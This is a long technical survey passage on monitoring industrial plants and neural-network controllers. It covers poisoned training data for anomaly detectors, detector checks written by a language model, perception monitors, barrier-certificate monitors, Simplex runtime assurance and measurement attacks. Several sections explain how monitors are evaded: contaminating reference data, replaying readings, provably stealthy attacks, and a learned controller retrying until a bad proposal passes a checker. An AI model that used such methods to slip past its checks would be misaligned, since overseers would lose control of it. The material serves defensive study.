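A long attack can enter a monitor's reference data while the monitor is running, but the data may also contain attacks from the start. An archive may label an attack period as normal because nobody noticed the attack or someone entered the wrong times. An intruder with access to the plant's stored records could also add attack data on purpose.

Ozbek and colleagues tested eleven detectors for this weakness on SWaT. They trained each one on normal data, then trained it again after contaminating that data by adding randomly chosen attack moments, adding the attack moments that most resembled average normal operation, or adding noise to some of the normal readings. Contamination made up 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the training data. They did not contaminate the data used for setting the threshold or for the final test, and each result is an average of three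 runs.

The detectors that scored highest when trained on clean data mostly lost the most when the training data was contaminated. The best, an autoencoder that reads sequences of 30 moments, fell from an F1 of 0.881 to 0.440 when Ozbek and colleagues added randomly chosen attack moments equal to 1% of the training data. A nearest-neighbour detector fell from 0.848 to 0.335. PCA began lower, at 0.813, but lost no more than 0.045 under any contamination. An isolation forest, which scores a moment by how few random splits of the data it takes to separate it from the rest, began at 0.733 and lost nothing. The added noise did little harm to any detector, though the study tried only one strength.

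Much of the difference comes from how each detector works. The nearest-neighbour detector scores a moment by its distance from the fifth-closest moment in the training data, so five similar attack moments there are enough to make that attack look normal. PCA fits the main directions of variation in the whole dataset, and a small share of attack moments barely changes them. In their worst cases, the nearest-neighbour detector and two related ones fell to an F1 of about 0.2, no better than an alarm that is always on.

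The test probably exaggerates the danger for most of the detectors. The random split meant that the hidden attack moments could come from the same attacks as the test moments, seconds apart. A plant with one old attack in its archive would lose less of its ability to detect a different attack. The experiment fits an intruder who inserts examples of an attack into the archive and later carries out that attack.

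### Physical checks written by a language model

GeCo's result on SWaT suggests that models of the physical process can work where purely statistical ones fail. Such models have been laborious to write, because an engineer has to derive and tune every equation for the particular plant.

Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour (2026), in *PIA*, gave this job to a language model. The model receives a description of the plant, including the layout of its tanks and pumps and the rules that switch them, along with software tools for examining a year of normal data. It never sees an attack. The design then goes through these steps:

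1. The model proposes a check, such as "the change in this tank's level should equal the inflow minus the outflow".
2. The software fits the unknown constants, such as the tank's floor area, on one part of the normal data.
3. It tries the check on another part and reports how often the check raises a false alarm. It also shifts a sensor reading by half a standard deviation and reports how often the check catches the shift.
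4. The model revises or drops weak checks, and finally submits between 4 and 24 of them.

The detector runs without the language model. It is a fixed list of formulas that an engineer can read, and each alarm identifies the equipment in the formula that triggered it. Designing the detector with Claude Opus 5.5 took a little over three minutes on average. The detector then processed three months of hourly data in 33 milliseconds.

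On BATADAL's test attacks, this detector had an average F1 of 0.878 over five separate designs, without point adjustment. PCA, the best of six statistical and neural detectors, had an F1 of 0.504. Its alarms were about as precise, but it flagged only 35% of attack hours, compared with 87% for this detector. The smaller model Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced detectors with an average F1 of 0.731.

The difference came almost entirely from four attacks in which the intruder hid the effects by replaying old readings or shifting current ones. The table shows the share of each attack's duration that the alarm was on.

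| Attack | PIA with Opus | PIA with Sonnet | Best of the six other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (concealed) | 85% | 77% | 30% |
| 9 (concealed) | 82% | 19% | 36% |
| 10 and 11 (not concealed) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 (concealed) | 96% | 51% | 35% |
| 13 (concealed) | 99% | 95% | 17% |
| 14 (false level sent to a controller) | 19% | 17% | 23% |

Most of the other detectors noticed the start of an attack and then lost it once the false readings took over.

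The tank shows why a physical check can catch a leak that a learned detector misses. Suppose that on an ordinary day the inflow swings between 4 and 8 cubic metres an hour and the pump follows with a lag, so the two flows often differ by as much as 1 cubic metre an hour. A detector that has learned only that the flows rise and fall together must tolerate that difference, so it misses the leak of 0.5 cubic metres an hour. The flow balance also uses the change in the water level. When the pump lags, the level rises by the amount the balance predicts, so the residual might stay within 1 centimetre an hour however much the flows swing, whereas the leak moves it by 5 centimetres an hour.

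Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues attribute their result to the way neural networks are trained. Training reduces the total error, and most of the variation in a water network comes from daily demand and from pumps switching on and off. The flow balance hardly varies, so it contributes little to that total. A neural network could in principle learn the balance from data, but it can also fit the data well while representing the balance poorly.

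A result from Shi and colleagues on HAI fits the explanation. They applied two scores to the same GDN residuals. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the score that gives extra weight to normally stable patterns caught 67% of attack moments, while a score like GDN's own caught 43%, though the two scores also differ in other ways.

A detector can also gain precision by accounting for the state of the equipment. *System-Aware Contextual Digital Twin for ICS Anomaly Diagnosis* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that learns a separate normal range for each combination of pump and valve settings. For example, a fast-rising tank level is normal when the pump is off but alarming when it is on.

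Physical checks also make concealment harder, because the intruder has to falsify every reading that appears in a check. In attack 13, the replayed pressure at one pumping station no longer agreed with the live pressure at the station next to it. The checks were less effective in attack 14, where the intruder altered a tank's level reading on its way to a controller while the level reported to the monitor stayed within its normal range. Every detector raised an alarm only around one brief disturbance.

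Testing the checks against data mattered more than having a description of the plant. When Opus wrote its checks from the description alone, its F1 score dropped by 0.28. When it had the data but only anonymous signal names and a one-sentence description, it still scored about 0.85, though its alarms pointed to the right equipment less often. The score with anonymous names makes it less likely that Opus was recalling BATADAL, which has been public for years.

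However, BATADAL is a single simulated network with seven test attacks. Simulated water follows its equations exactly, whereas real pumps wear. BATADAL also has little of the drift that overwhelmed four detectors on SWaT. Shi and colleagues trained GDN on it three times, and by their rule the reference should not have been updated in any of the three runs. The BATADAL test of the language model's checks doesn't show how many would still work after a year in a real plant. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues leave open how to revise the checks when the plant or its sensors change.

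Their study also does not compare the language model's detector with one written by an engineer, which is the kind it would replace. The intruders in BATADAL did not know which checks they had to satisfy. Simple flow balances also do not work for every plant. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* notes that they do not apply to HAI's heating loops.

GeCo's results outside SWaT are mixed. Without updating, it had an AUC of 0.68 on WADI, compared with 0.89 for the neural detector NSIBF. On HAI, three of the four neural detectors did slightly better than GeCo.

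## What can a monitor catch when the controller is a neural network?

The monitors described so far look for a mismatch, such as a water level that disagrees with the flow balance. A neural network can make a bad decision without causing a mismatch. Suppose the network that controls the tank lets the water rise slowly to 2.8 metres. The sensor correctly reads 2.8, the pump runs at the speed the network commanded, and the residual stays at zero. Similarly, Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses even though the cars' sensors worked and their software ran as written.

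A fixed limit at 2.5 metres would still catch the error in the tank, because an engineer can say which levels are wrong. Nobody can write such a limit for the pixels of a camera image. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) lists other difficulties: engineers cannot easily trace how a network reached an answer, they cannot test it on every possible image, and the network can report high confidence in a wrong answer.

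*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that draws a box around the runway in images from a landing aircraft's camera. The landing system calculates the aircraft's position from where the runway appears in the image. If the box is too far to the left, the calculated position is wrong even though no component has broken.

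### What a monitor can read

A monitor can read the network's inputs, its confidence, its internal activity or its outputs, and each choice leaves different errors uncaught.

Dario and colleagues built an input monitor that measures four properties of an image: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and the amount of edge detail. They compute these for every training image, fit a curve to each property's values and mark off the most extreme ones, such as the outermost 1%. During a landing, the monitor measures each new image and rejects it if any of the four values is extreme. It runs before the network processes the image, so it works with any network. It would probably reject an image whitened by fog but miss a truck parked on the runway, because the truck would hardly change the four values.

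A second kind of input monitor uses other instruments to check the operating conditions. For the runway network, it checks that the aircraft is within the limits the designers planned for, such as a distance of no more than 3 nautical miles from the runway and a roll of no more than 10 degrees. Engineers can verify such rules, but the rules cannot catch a mistake that the network makes on a normal approach.

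A confidence monitor rejects a neural network's answer if the network's confidence in it is below a threshold, say 80%. This takes almost no computing power. The network scores each possible answer, and the usual conversion to percentages, called softmax, raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Scores of 4 for "lamp post", 1 for "person" and 1 for "bin" become 91%, 4.5% and 4.5%, so the monitor accepts "lamp post". If the object is a person, the monitor misses the error, because the 91% is only a rescaled score and does not mean that such answers are right 91% of the time. Ferreira and colleagues report that these monitors show promise at spotting unusual inputs but seem to do worse at spotting errors.

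Other monitors read the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. To build a box monitor, engineers run the network on the training images and record the activations of one layer whenever the answer is right. They group similar records, and the range of each activation within a group defines that group's box. If a box runs from 2 to 5 on one activation and from 0 to 1 on another, a new answer with activations of 3 and 0.5 passes, and one with 3 and 4 fails unless it falls inside another box. The monitor misses a wrong answer whenever the object the network misidentified produces activations that fall inside a box. Engineers also have to choose which layer to monitor, and Ferreira and colleagues found no settled guidance for that choice.

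An output monitor can compare a network's outputs over time. If a detector finds a pedestrian in four video frames out of five, the gap is suspicious, because people do not vanish for a fraction of a second. But if the detector misses the pedestrian in every frame, the monitor raises no alarm. An independent sensor can help with that error, since a laser scanner may register an obstacle where the camera network reports an empty road. The scanner can check shapes and distances, such as whether a bus is ahead, but not whether the car should wait for the bus.

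### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Researchers often test these monitors by mixing images like the training data with images from elsewhere and measuring how well the monitor separates the two. This test uses unfamiliarity as a proxy for error. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argued in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that it is a poor proxy. Others had already studied how to detect unfamiliar inputs and how to detect a network's errors, but Guérin and colleagues explicitly distinguished the two problems. They called the second out-of-model-scope detection, which means finding the inputs that a particular network gets wrong.

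Their figures for one network show the difference. The network labels small photographs of things such as cats and trucks. It labels 93.7% of its ordinary test photographs correctly, and 55.2% when the researchers brighten them by a factor of three. The table covers 1,000 photographs of each kind and is based on a hypothetical perfect out-of-distribution monitor, which rejects every brightened photograph and accepts every ordinary one.

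| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** (accepted) | 937 good answers used | 63 errors missed |
| **Unfamiliar input** (rejected) | 552 good answers lost | 448 errors caught |

The monitor misses 12% of the errors and rejects 37% of the correct answers. Making it better at detecting unfamiliar photographs cannot help, because it already detects all of them, and the 63 errors it misses are on photographs like those in the training data.

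The even mix of ordinary and brightened photographs also makes the monitor look more effective. If only one photograph in 100 were brightened, the same perfect monitor would catch about 7% of the errors, because nearly all of them would occur on ordinary photographs. A plant that mostly runs under familiar conditions is closer to this case.

Guérin and colleagues tested the point on a larger scale. They paired each of three standard image collections with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three sets showed things outside the network's list of labels, three contained distorted images, and three contained images altered to fool the network. They ran the resulting 27 datasets through two types of network.

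They first simulated a perfect out-of-distribution monitor. On images of things the network had no label for, where such a monitor should do best, it missed more than 7% of the network's errors in over half of the tests. On the distorted and deliberately altered images, it missed a larger share of errors and also rejected many correct answers.

They then compared six real monitors and found that the ranking depended on the task. A box monitor was clearly the best at catching errors but did not stand out at recognising unfamiliar images, so an engineer who chose a monitor by its published out-of-distribution score could pick the wrong one.

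"Unfamiliar" is also hard to define. When the brightness is doubled, the network still gets 80% of the photographs right, and researchers have to decide whether those photographs count as out-of-distribution. It is easier to determine whether an answer is wrong, at least on labelled test images.

A network misclassifies a few of its own training images, 127 out of 50,000 in one case, and including these images makes the monitor's boxes larger. The study also found that leaving them out raised the average share of errors that a simple box monitor caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

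### Runways and missed people

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the network's training data. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway or drew a box that did not closely match it. Without a monitor, the network failed on 20% of the images. The percentages below are derived from their results.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected |
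|---|---|---|
| Approach limits | 23% | 20% |
| Four image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Activation boxes | 20% | 8% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% |

The first two monitors did little better than rejecting images at random, which would give the same score in both columns. The activation boxes did better but still missed four out of five errors.

Dario and colleagues conclude that the three monitors complement each other because together they catch nearly the sum of what each catches alone. This is weak evidence, since three monitors that rejected images independently and at random, at rates of 23%, 20% and 20%, would together also catch about half the errors. Some of the "correct results" that the approach limits rejected came from approaches the system was never meant to handle, so rejecting them was arguably right. Dario and colleagues themselves conclude that the monitors reject too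 many good results for use in safety-critical systems.

The researchers then corrupted the images with fog, blur, noise and excess brightness. Under the mildest noise, the image-property monitor caught every error, but only by rejecting 99.8% of images. That may be acceptable if the noise means the camera is broken, and Dario and colleagues argue that such conditions are rare. Under the heaviest noise, the activation boxes caught 6% of the errors while rejecting 46% of the correct results, which is worse than chance. One likely reason is that this monitor examines the activations behind each runway the network has found, so it has nothing to examine when the network finds no runway.

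Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, built a monitor for exactly that kind of silence. Its task is to flag images in which an object detector has missed at least one person. It uses a second network, a general-purpose vision model called DINO, and works in four steps:

1. The detector and DINO process the same image separately.
2. Two small trained networks turn the detector's activations and DINO's description of the image into lists of 64 numbers.
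3. The monitor measures the angle between the two lists, treating each as a direction in space.
4. If the angle is too wide, it rejects the image as unsafe.

The researchers trained the monitor on tens of thousands of photographs, each labelled by whether the detector had found everyone in it. They set the threshold so that the monitor would reject 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone.

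On 2,693 test photographs, the detector alone found 64.3% of the people. In the photographs that the monitor accepted, the detector found 84.5%. This gain comes entirely from rejecting photographs, since the monitor does not find people itself. Zimmermann and colleagues do not give the share of failures caught at this threshold, but their figures imply that at least 57% of the missed people were in rejected photographs. With each of three out-of-distribution monitors at the same false alarm rate, the detector found only 65.1% to 65.5% of the people in accepted photographs, hardly better than with no monitor.

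That comparison is a little unfair, because the out-of-distribution monitors were trained only on photographs without failures. A simpler monitor that used DINO alone, but was trained on the same labels as the new one, reached 69.1%. So labelled failures help, and comparing the two networks seems to help more.

The monitor helps less on unfamiliar images. The researchers kept the same threshold and tested it on cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and bad weather. On average, the detector found 29.1% of the people without the monitor and 34.2% in the images the monitor accepted. (The paper's conclusion also gives 85% for unfamiliar images, which its own results contradict.) In bad weather, which matters most for a driverless car, the figure rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. Even in the ordinary photographs the monitor accepted, the detector missed about one person in six. The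 monitor also has to run a second large network on every image, and the researchers have not yet studied the delay this causes.

### A running bet against a safety certificate

Another kind of monitor ignores how the network reaches its decisions and follows where they take the plant. It uses a barrier certificate, a function B that gives each state of the plant a danger score. The score must meet three conditions:

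- It is never negative.
- It is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- While the plant is in a safe state, its average value does not rise from one step to the next.

If all three hold, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the score at the start.

For the tank, suppose that any level more than 1 metre above or below the 2-metre target is unsafe. The square of the distance from the target, in metres, could serve as B. It equals 1 at the edges of the safe range, and 0.16 when the water is 0.4 metres off target. If the third condition holds, a tank that starts there has at most a 16% chance of ever leaving the safe range. (Ripples would break the condition when the water is exactly on target, so a real tank would need a slightly looser version.)

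For a robot arm, nobody can write down a suitable B, so engineers train a neural network to produce one from sample runs. The third condition may then fail in states the samples did not cover, or after the robot changes. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that tests this condition while the robot works.

The monitor accumulates evidence like a gambler betting that the danger score will rise. The gambler's money, M, starts at 1, and after each step

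new M = old M × (1 + bet × change in B)

With a bet of 2, a rise of 0.05 in the score multiplies M by 1.1, and a fall of 0.05 multiplies it by 0.9. The monitor must choose each bet before the step it applies to, and the bet may not exceed 1/B, which keeps M from going below zero. Cao and colleagues' rule sets a larger bet when the score has been climbing steadily and a bet of zero when it has recently been falling. The monitor raises an alarm if M reaches a threshold, such as 20.

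A threshold of 20 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% over the whole run. If the certificate is valid, the score does not rise on average, whatever the betting rule. A gambler who starts such a game with $1 and stops on reaching $20 therefore finishes with at most $1 on average, so she can reach $20 at most one time in 20. The mathematician Jean Ville published the general result in 1939. The 5% limit holds however often the monitor checks M, whereas with a fixed chance of a false alarm at each reading, the chance of at least one would grow with the number of readings.

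The guarantee covers one run at a time, so a robot that does 100 runs a day could still have five false alarms a day. To keep the chance of any false alarm in those 100 runs below 5%, the threshold for each run would have to rise from 20 to 2,000, which delays real alarms.

The guarantee also covers only false alarms and does not limit how many dangerous runs the monitor misses. Suppose the water in the tank starts 0.4 metres off target and moves steadily to the edge of the safe range. The score rises from 0.16 to 1, a factor of 6.25. Because no bet may exceed 1/B, M can grow by at most the same factor, so it stays well below the alarm threshold of 20 and the monitor misses the run. If the water starts only 0.1 metres off target, the score starts at 0.01, and the largest permitted bets would raise an alarm at about 0.45 metres.

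An alarm doesn't always mean danger, either. In one simulated system, Cao and colleagues added a disturbance that made the certificate invalid. The monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs, but the system never left its safe region.

They also tested the monitor on a simulated robot arm. A pre-trained network called π0.5 turned camera images and a written instruction into movements for three tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. The researchers introduced six faults, which either distorted the network's commands or pushed the arm with a constant force. They counted a run as unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace.

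Without a monitor, the arm left the box in 83 of 180 faulty runs. When the monitor's alarm was set to stop the arm, the number fell to 19. The monitor raised no alarms in 30 runs without faults, but 30 runs are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of several per cent. In many of the missed cases, the arm left the box within two seconds, before enough evidence had built up to trigger an alarm.

To get this result, the researchers used a threshold that rose from about 3.7 to 10 over each 15-second run, because they wanted to avoid late alarms. By their theorem, this raises the upper limit on the chance of a false alarm to about 27% per run. With a constant threshold of 10, which keeps that limit at 10%, the arm left the box in 40 runs.

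The test was easier than real use in one respect, because the monitor read the exact positions and speeds of the arm and the objects from the simulator. On a real robot, it would have to estimate them, perhaps from a camera. The test also does not show how well the monitor catches the network's own errors, because the faults affected only the arm or the commands the network had already issued. The monitor could not catch all of the network's errors, since an arm can put the bowl in the wrong place without leaving the box.

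### When no detector is enough

All these methods assume that the monitor receives genuine readings. In *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022) studied attackers who can falsify the camera images and, if necessary, other readings. Like the total variation bound for noisy readings, their result applies to every possible detector.

They call an attack ε-stealthy if no detector's rate of true alarms can exceed its rate of false alarms by more than ε. If ε is 0.05, for example, a monitor with a 1% chance of a false alarm has at most a 6% chance of detecting the attack. They prove that such attacks can drive a plant far from its target under these conditions:

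- The plant is unstable without control, like a pendulum balanced upright.
- With the controller running, the plant returns quickly to its target after a disturbance. If the plant or controller is far from linear, it has to return faster.
- The attacker knows the plant's equations and can falsify the readings that the controller and the monitor use.
- The attacker has a good estimate of the plant's true state.

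An attacker with an exact estimate can make ε as close to zero as they like. Without an estimate, the attacker generally has to choose between doing more damage and leaving less evidence. A plant with linear equations is more vulnerable because the attacker does not need the estimate.

The condition about returning quickly is surprising, since engineers normally want a controller to do that. The detector looks for a difference between readings during the attack and readings in normal operation. A controller that settles quickly makes this difference shrink quickly, so the detector has less evidence to accumulate. The attack needs less time to cause damage when the plant is more unstable, because the plant then diverges faster without correct control.

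A slower controller would be a poor defence because it would also handle ordinary disturbances worse. It might not help either, since Khazraei and colleagues stress that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a plant that fails to meet them may still be vulnerable. They also note that a less accurate camera network can make an attack harder to hide, but that too worsens control in normal operation.

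As in the 14-bus power grid, one protected reading can expose the attack. A protected angle sensor at the pivot would show the pendulum falling even if the camera images showed it upright.

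## What should happen after an alarm when no operator is present?

If the water in an unattended tank starts rising, it will keep rising until someone arrives unless a machine responds to the alarm. The usual way to automate the response is runtime assurance, which pairs an unverified controller with a monitor and a simple, verified fallback controller. When the system nears an unsafe state, the monitor switches control to the fallback.

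### The Simplex architecture

The idea came from factories where people were afraid to change the software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant whose researchers had found a way to improve its product with only small edits to the control program. But the technician who wrote the program had left, the last attempt to edit it had halted production, and the line manager talked the company out of trying again.

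The standard protection was to run copies of the software on several computers and take a majority vote. Voting does not help against a design mistake, because every copy contains it. It also hinders upgrades, since a new version on a minority of the computers is always outvoted, and a bug on the majority brings the system down.

In Sha and colleagues' alternative, the Simplex architecture, a new controller runs the plant while a trusted one stays ready to take over. They demonstrated it on an inverted pendulum, a pole that a computer keeps balanced upright. Audience members could rewrite the control program as it ran and insert any bugs they liked, but the pole stayed at least as well controlled as before.

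For the tank, a Simplex system would have three parts:

- The untrusted controller is a neural network that sets the inflow and the pump.
- The fallback is a few lines of code that close the inlet valve.
- The switching rule reads the water level and determines which of the two has control.

Engineers have to verify only the fallback and the switching rule, which are both small, so they can retrain the network every week without repeating the safety analysis.

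The switching rule rejects a command only if it might take the plant beyond what the fallback can handle. It does not judge whether the command is correct, because there is often no way to check. Sha contrasts this with sorting a list in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. A program can quickly check that a list is in order, so it can accept the output of a fast, unverified sorter when the output is right and use a slow, verified one otherwise. But nobody can say whether 5.5 or 5.7 cubic metres an hour is the correct pump speed. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a simpler one based on control laws from the older 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the simpler one can stabilise.

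A switching rule based on stopping distance can therefore allow bad decisions. It would have let a Waymo car continue creeping past a stopped school bus, because the car could still brake at any moment.

Researchers still build on the Simplex design. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for machines that use large language and vision models. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies the design to deep-learning controllers. It reports that the fallback typically just halts the machine, and that engineers have to design the switching rule separately for each system.

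The safety guarantee also holds only if the fallback and the switching rule run in every control cycle, so an operating-system crash can void it (*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, 2017). The design in *S3A* (2012) puts both on a separate chip, where a crash of the main computer cannot stop them.

### Where the fallback can still recover

A plant can still be within its limits when it is too late to keep it there. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything, but no brakes can stop it in time. The switching rule must therefore switch to the fallback while the plant is still in the recoverable set, the states from which the fallback can keep it within its limits from then on.

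For the car, the edge of this set is the highest safe speed at each distance from the wall, which is √(2 × braking rate × distance). A car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared and is 25 metres from the wall must be going no faster than 20 metres per second.

For more complicated plants, engineers can calculate a recoverable set in advance or have the computer simulate the fallback from the current state while the plant runs. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), sets calculated in advance take little computing power to use but are over-cautious, so the fallback takes over unnecessarily. Calculation during operation takes computing power that small devices may lack. Hobbs and colleagues add that simulations can become less accurate the further ahead they run.

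### The time budget

Suppose the switching rule gives control to the fallback at 2.5 metres, which leaves a margin of 0.5 metres below the tank's brim. The most dangerous thing the network can do is open the inlet fully and stop the pump. If the main then delivers 36 cubic metres an hour, the water rises 1 millimetre a second. It keeps rising until the valve has closed, so the tank stays safe if

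margin > fastest rise × (detection time + switching time + actuation time)

With 500 millimetres of margin and a rise of 1 millimetre a second, the three times must total less than 500 seconds. For example, the rule might wait 30 seconds for several high readings in a row, so that a ripple does not trigger it. Switching might then take 10 seconds and closing the valve 120. The total is 160 seconds, during which the water rises at most 160 millimetres. The owner could raise the switching level to 2.8 metres and still have 40 millimetres to spare. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the same method for other plants. Engineers shrink the recoverable set by a margin based on the plant's fastest rate of change and the length of a time step.

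Checking a command takes time too. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026), on AI that manages communication networks, notes that choosing an action, checking it and carrying it out must all fit within one control cycle, so fast loops may have time for only a few checks. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026) estimates that the whole loop takes about 7 seconds for AI agents that manage a mobile network. The agents act every 5 seconds, observing the network takes about 1 second, delivering a command takes about 0.27 seconds, and the check itself adds almost nothing.

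Detection time is the hardest delay to limit, because a stealthy attack may never set off an alarm. *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2017) describes a design that does not need detection. A separate timer restarts the control computer on schedule, and each restart loads clean software. A fallback controller then runs the plant, with outside connections closed, while the computer calculates how long the plant could withstand the worst possible commands and still recover after another restart. The computer sets the timer to restart it within that period, then starts the main controller. The timer accepts only one setting per restart, so an intruder cannot postpone the next restart.

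The longest safe interval was 6,235 seconds (about 1 hour 44 minutes) for a simulated warehouse that has to stay between 20 and 30°C, and 1.23 seconds for a model helicopter. The helicopter's interval is too short for tasks such as connecting to a remote server. Drones and power-grid components may have similarly short intervals.

Slow errors often leave time for someone to respond. If the water rises 5 centimetres an hour, the half-metre margin lasts ten hours, long enough for someone to drive to the site. A switching rule based on the true level also doesn't need to detect the cause, because it acts at 2.5 metres however slowly the water rises.

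Some slow errors are still dangerous:

- **The sensor drifts downwards.** The real level climbs while the reading stays at 2 metres, so the switching rule never acts, and another monitor has to find the drift from the residual. A drift one-fifth as fast gives that monitor five times as long, but if the residual also shifts by one-fifth as much, it needs 25 times as long by Lorden's formula.
- **The damage has no threshold.** Contaminated water harms customers from the first glass, at any water level.
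- **The fallback itself decays.** A valve that slowly seizes causes no trouble until the night someone needs it, so the system should close it regularly as a test.
- **The error speeds up.** In Ohio in 2003, the grid deteriorated for about an hour and then collapsed within minutes. The budget has to use the fastest rate that could follow, which may be far higher than the current one.

### When some of the readings are false

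An intruder can defeat the switching rule by falsifying its readings. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) considers a rule that interrupts the controller only when the plant has actually left its normal range, and an intruder who can corrupt any q of the measurement channels. Al-Eryani proves that such a rule can guarantee safety if, after any 2q channels are removed, the rest still determine the safety-relevant quantity. If they do not, and the untrusted controller can push the plant in the direction the readings do not show, the guarantee fails.

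Each additional gauge that an intruder can corrupt means a tank needs two more gauges in total. If a tank has two level gauges, and one reads 2.0 metres while the other reads 2.8, either could be false. A third gauge shows which one is false, because the two genuine readings outnumber it. If the intruder can corrupt two gauges, the tank needs five, because four could split two against two.

| Gauges the intruder can corrupt (q) | Gauges needed (2q + 1) | Worst split with one gauge fewer |
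|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 against 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 against 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 against 3 |

The channels can be different types of instruments. Pressure readings and flow records also count if, together with the plant's equations, they determine the level.

The rule also needs only the quantity that matters for safety. Al-Eryani simulated a ring of six mobile-phone cells in which the danger is overload. The ring could tolerate one corrupted channel if the rule needed the load in every cell, two if it needed only the load in one particular cell, and three if it needed only the total load.

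Six of the channels in this simulation carry measurements from phones, which an intruder can own. The others are counters inside the base stations, which phones cannot falsify. With two counters, the network tolerated one corrupted channel. With three, it tolerated two if any channel could be corrupted, and six if only the phone channels could be. The limit rises from two to six because three counters known to be trustworthy are enough to determine the state of the whole ring, so the rule can ignore the phones.

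These results assume noise-free measurements. With noise, the 2q condition is still necessary, but it no longer guarantees that the rule can tell a safe state from an unsafe one. The calculation is also sensitive to modelling errors. When Al-Eryani fitted a model to the simulated network's output, an error of about 0.14% in the model raised the apparent tolerance from one corrupted channel to three. He recommends counting a quantity as measurable only if it stands out from the noise by a stated margin, which brought the apparent tolerance back to one. He also warns that the numbers are specific to one small simulated network.

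A more cautious rule can stay safe even when the 2q condition fails, by acting on the most dangerous state that fits the readings. If the tank's two gauges read 2.0 and 2.8, the rule uses 2.8 and closes the inlet. In one simulated attack, a rule that accepted the intruder's false readings never switched to the fallback, and the load rose to 53 times the limit. The cautious rule switched in time, and the load peaked at 58% of the limit. However, an intruder who can falsify one gauge can make the cautious rule cut off the tank's supply at any time.

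### When the controller keeps trying

A learned controller can also get past a check by accident, simply by making many proposals. Suppose a checker tests each proposed inflow with a rough simulation and wrongly admits a bad proposal 1% of the time. When it rejects one, the controller proposes another. If the controller makes 50 bad proposals and the checker's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

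1 − (1 − 0.01)⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*. With a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one error reaches 40% after ten proposals and 92% after fifty. This can happen without a malicious controller, because many planning programs generate a batch of options and use the first one that passes.

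The 39% figure holds only if every proposal is bad and the checker's errors are independent. If the checker makes the same mistake each time, for instance because it has misread the water level, repetition doesn't raise the chance. If its mistakes never coincide, the chance rises to 50%.

Wan and colleagues address this by working out the whole set of safe actions before considering any proposal. Suppose the tank's level is 2.2 metres, give or take 3 centimetres, and the controller sets the inflow for the next ten minutes. To stay below 2.5 metres even with the pump stopped, the water may rise by at most 27 centimetres, or 2.7 cubic metres. Any inflow up to 16 cubic metres an hour therefore won't cause an overflow. The system accepts any proposal within that limit and switches to the fallback for anything above it. Making 5,000 proposals instead of 50 doesn't improve the controller's chance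 of getting a bad one accepted.

Wan and colleagues prove that the worst any controller can do under this scheme is exploit a mistake in the set. If the calculation is deterministic, the only remaining source of such mistakes at the time of the decision is a wrong estimate of the plant's state. The risk can still add up over successive decisions, but it does not grow with the number of proposals at each one.

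The scheme requires that the controller reach the valve only through the check, and that none of the controller's output can loosen the limit. Skipping the check whenever the network's confidence score is high, for example, would remove the protection. If both requirements are met, a poor controller mainly reduces service, because its proposals often fall outside the safe set and the fallback takes over.

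### When the intervention causes the harm

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16 fighter jets shows how seriously designers take wrong interventions. When the system predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and the system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

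Hobbs and colleagues report that the designers of the collision avoidance system ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot said in a study that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. To find out how late the system could act, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they became uncomfortable. They used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, and any earlier recovery counts as a nuisance.

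The system also disables itself if an instrument it relies on fails, because a false reading could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. That is reasonable with a pilot on board, but at an unattended plant, disabling the fallback would leave the untrusted controller with no backup. The fallback there needs a second source of readings.

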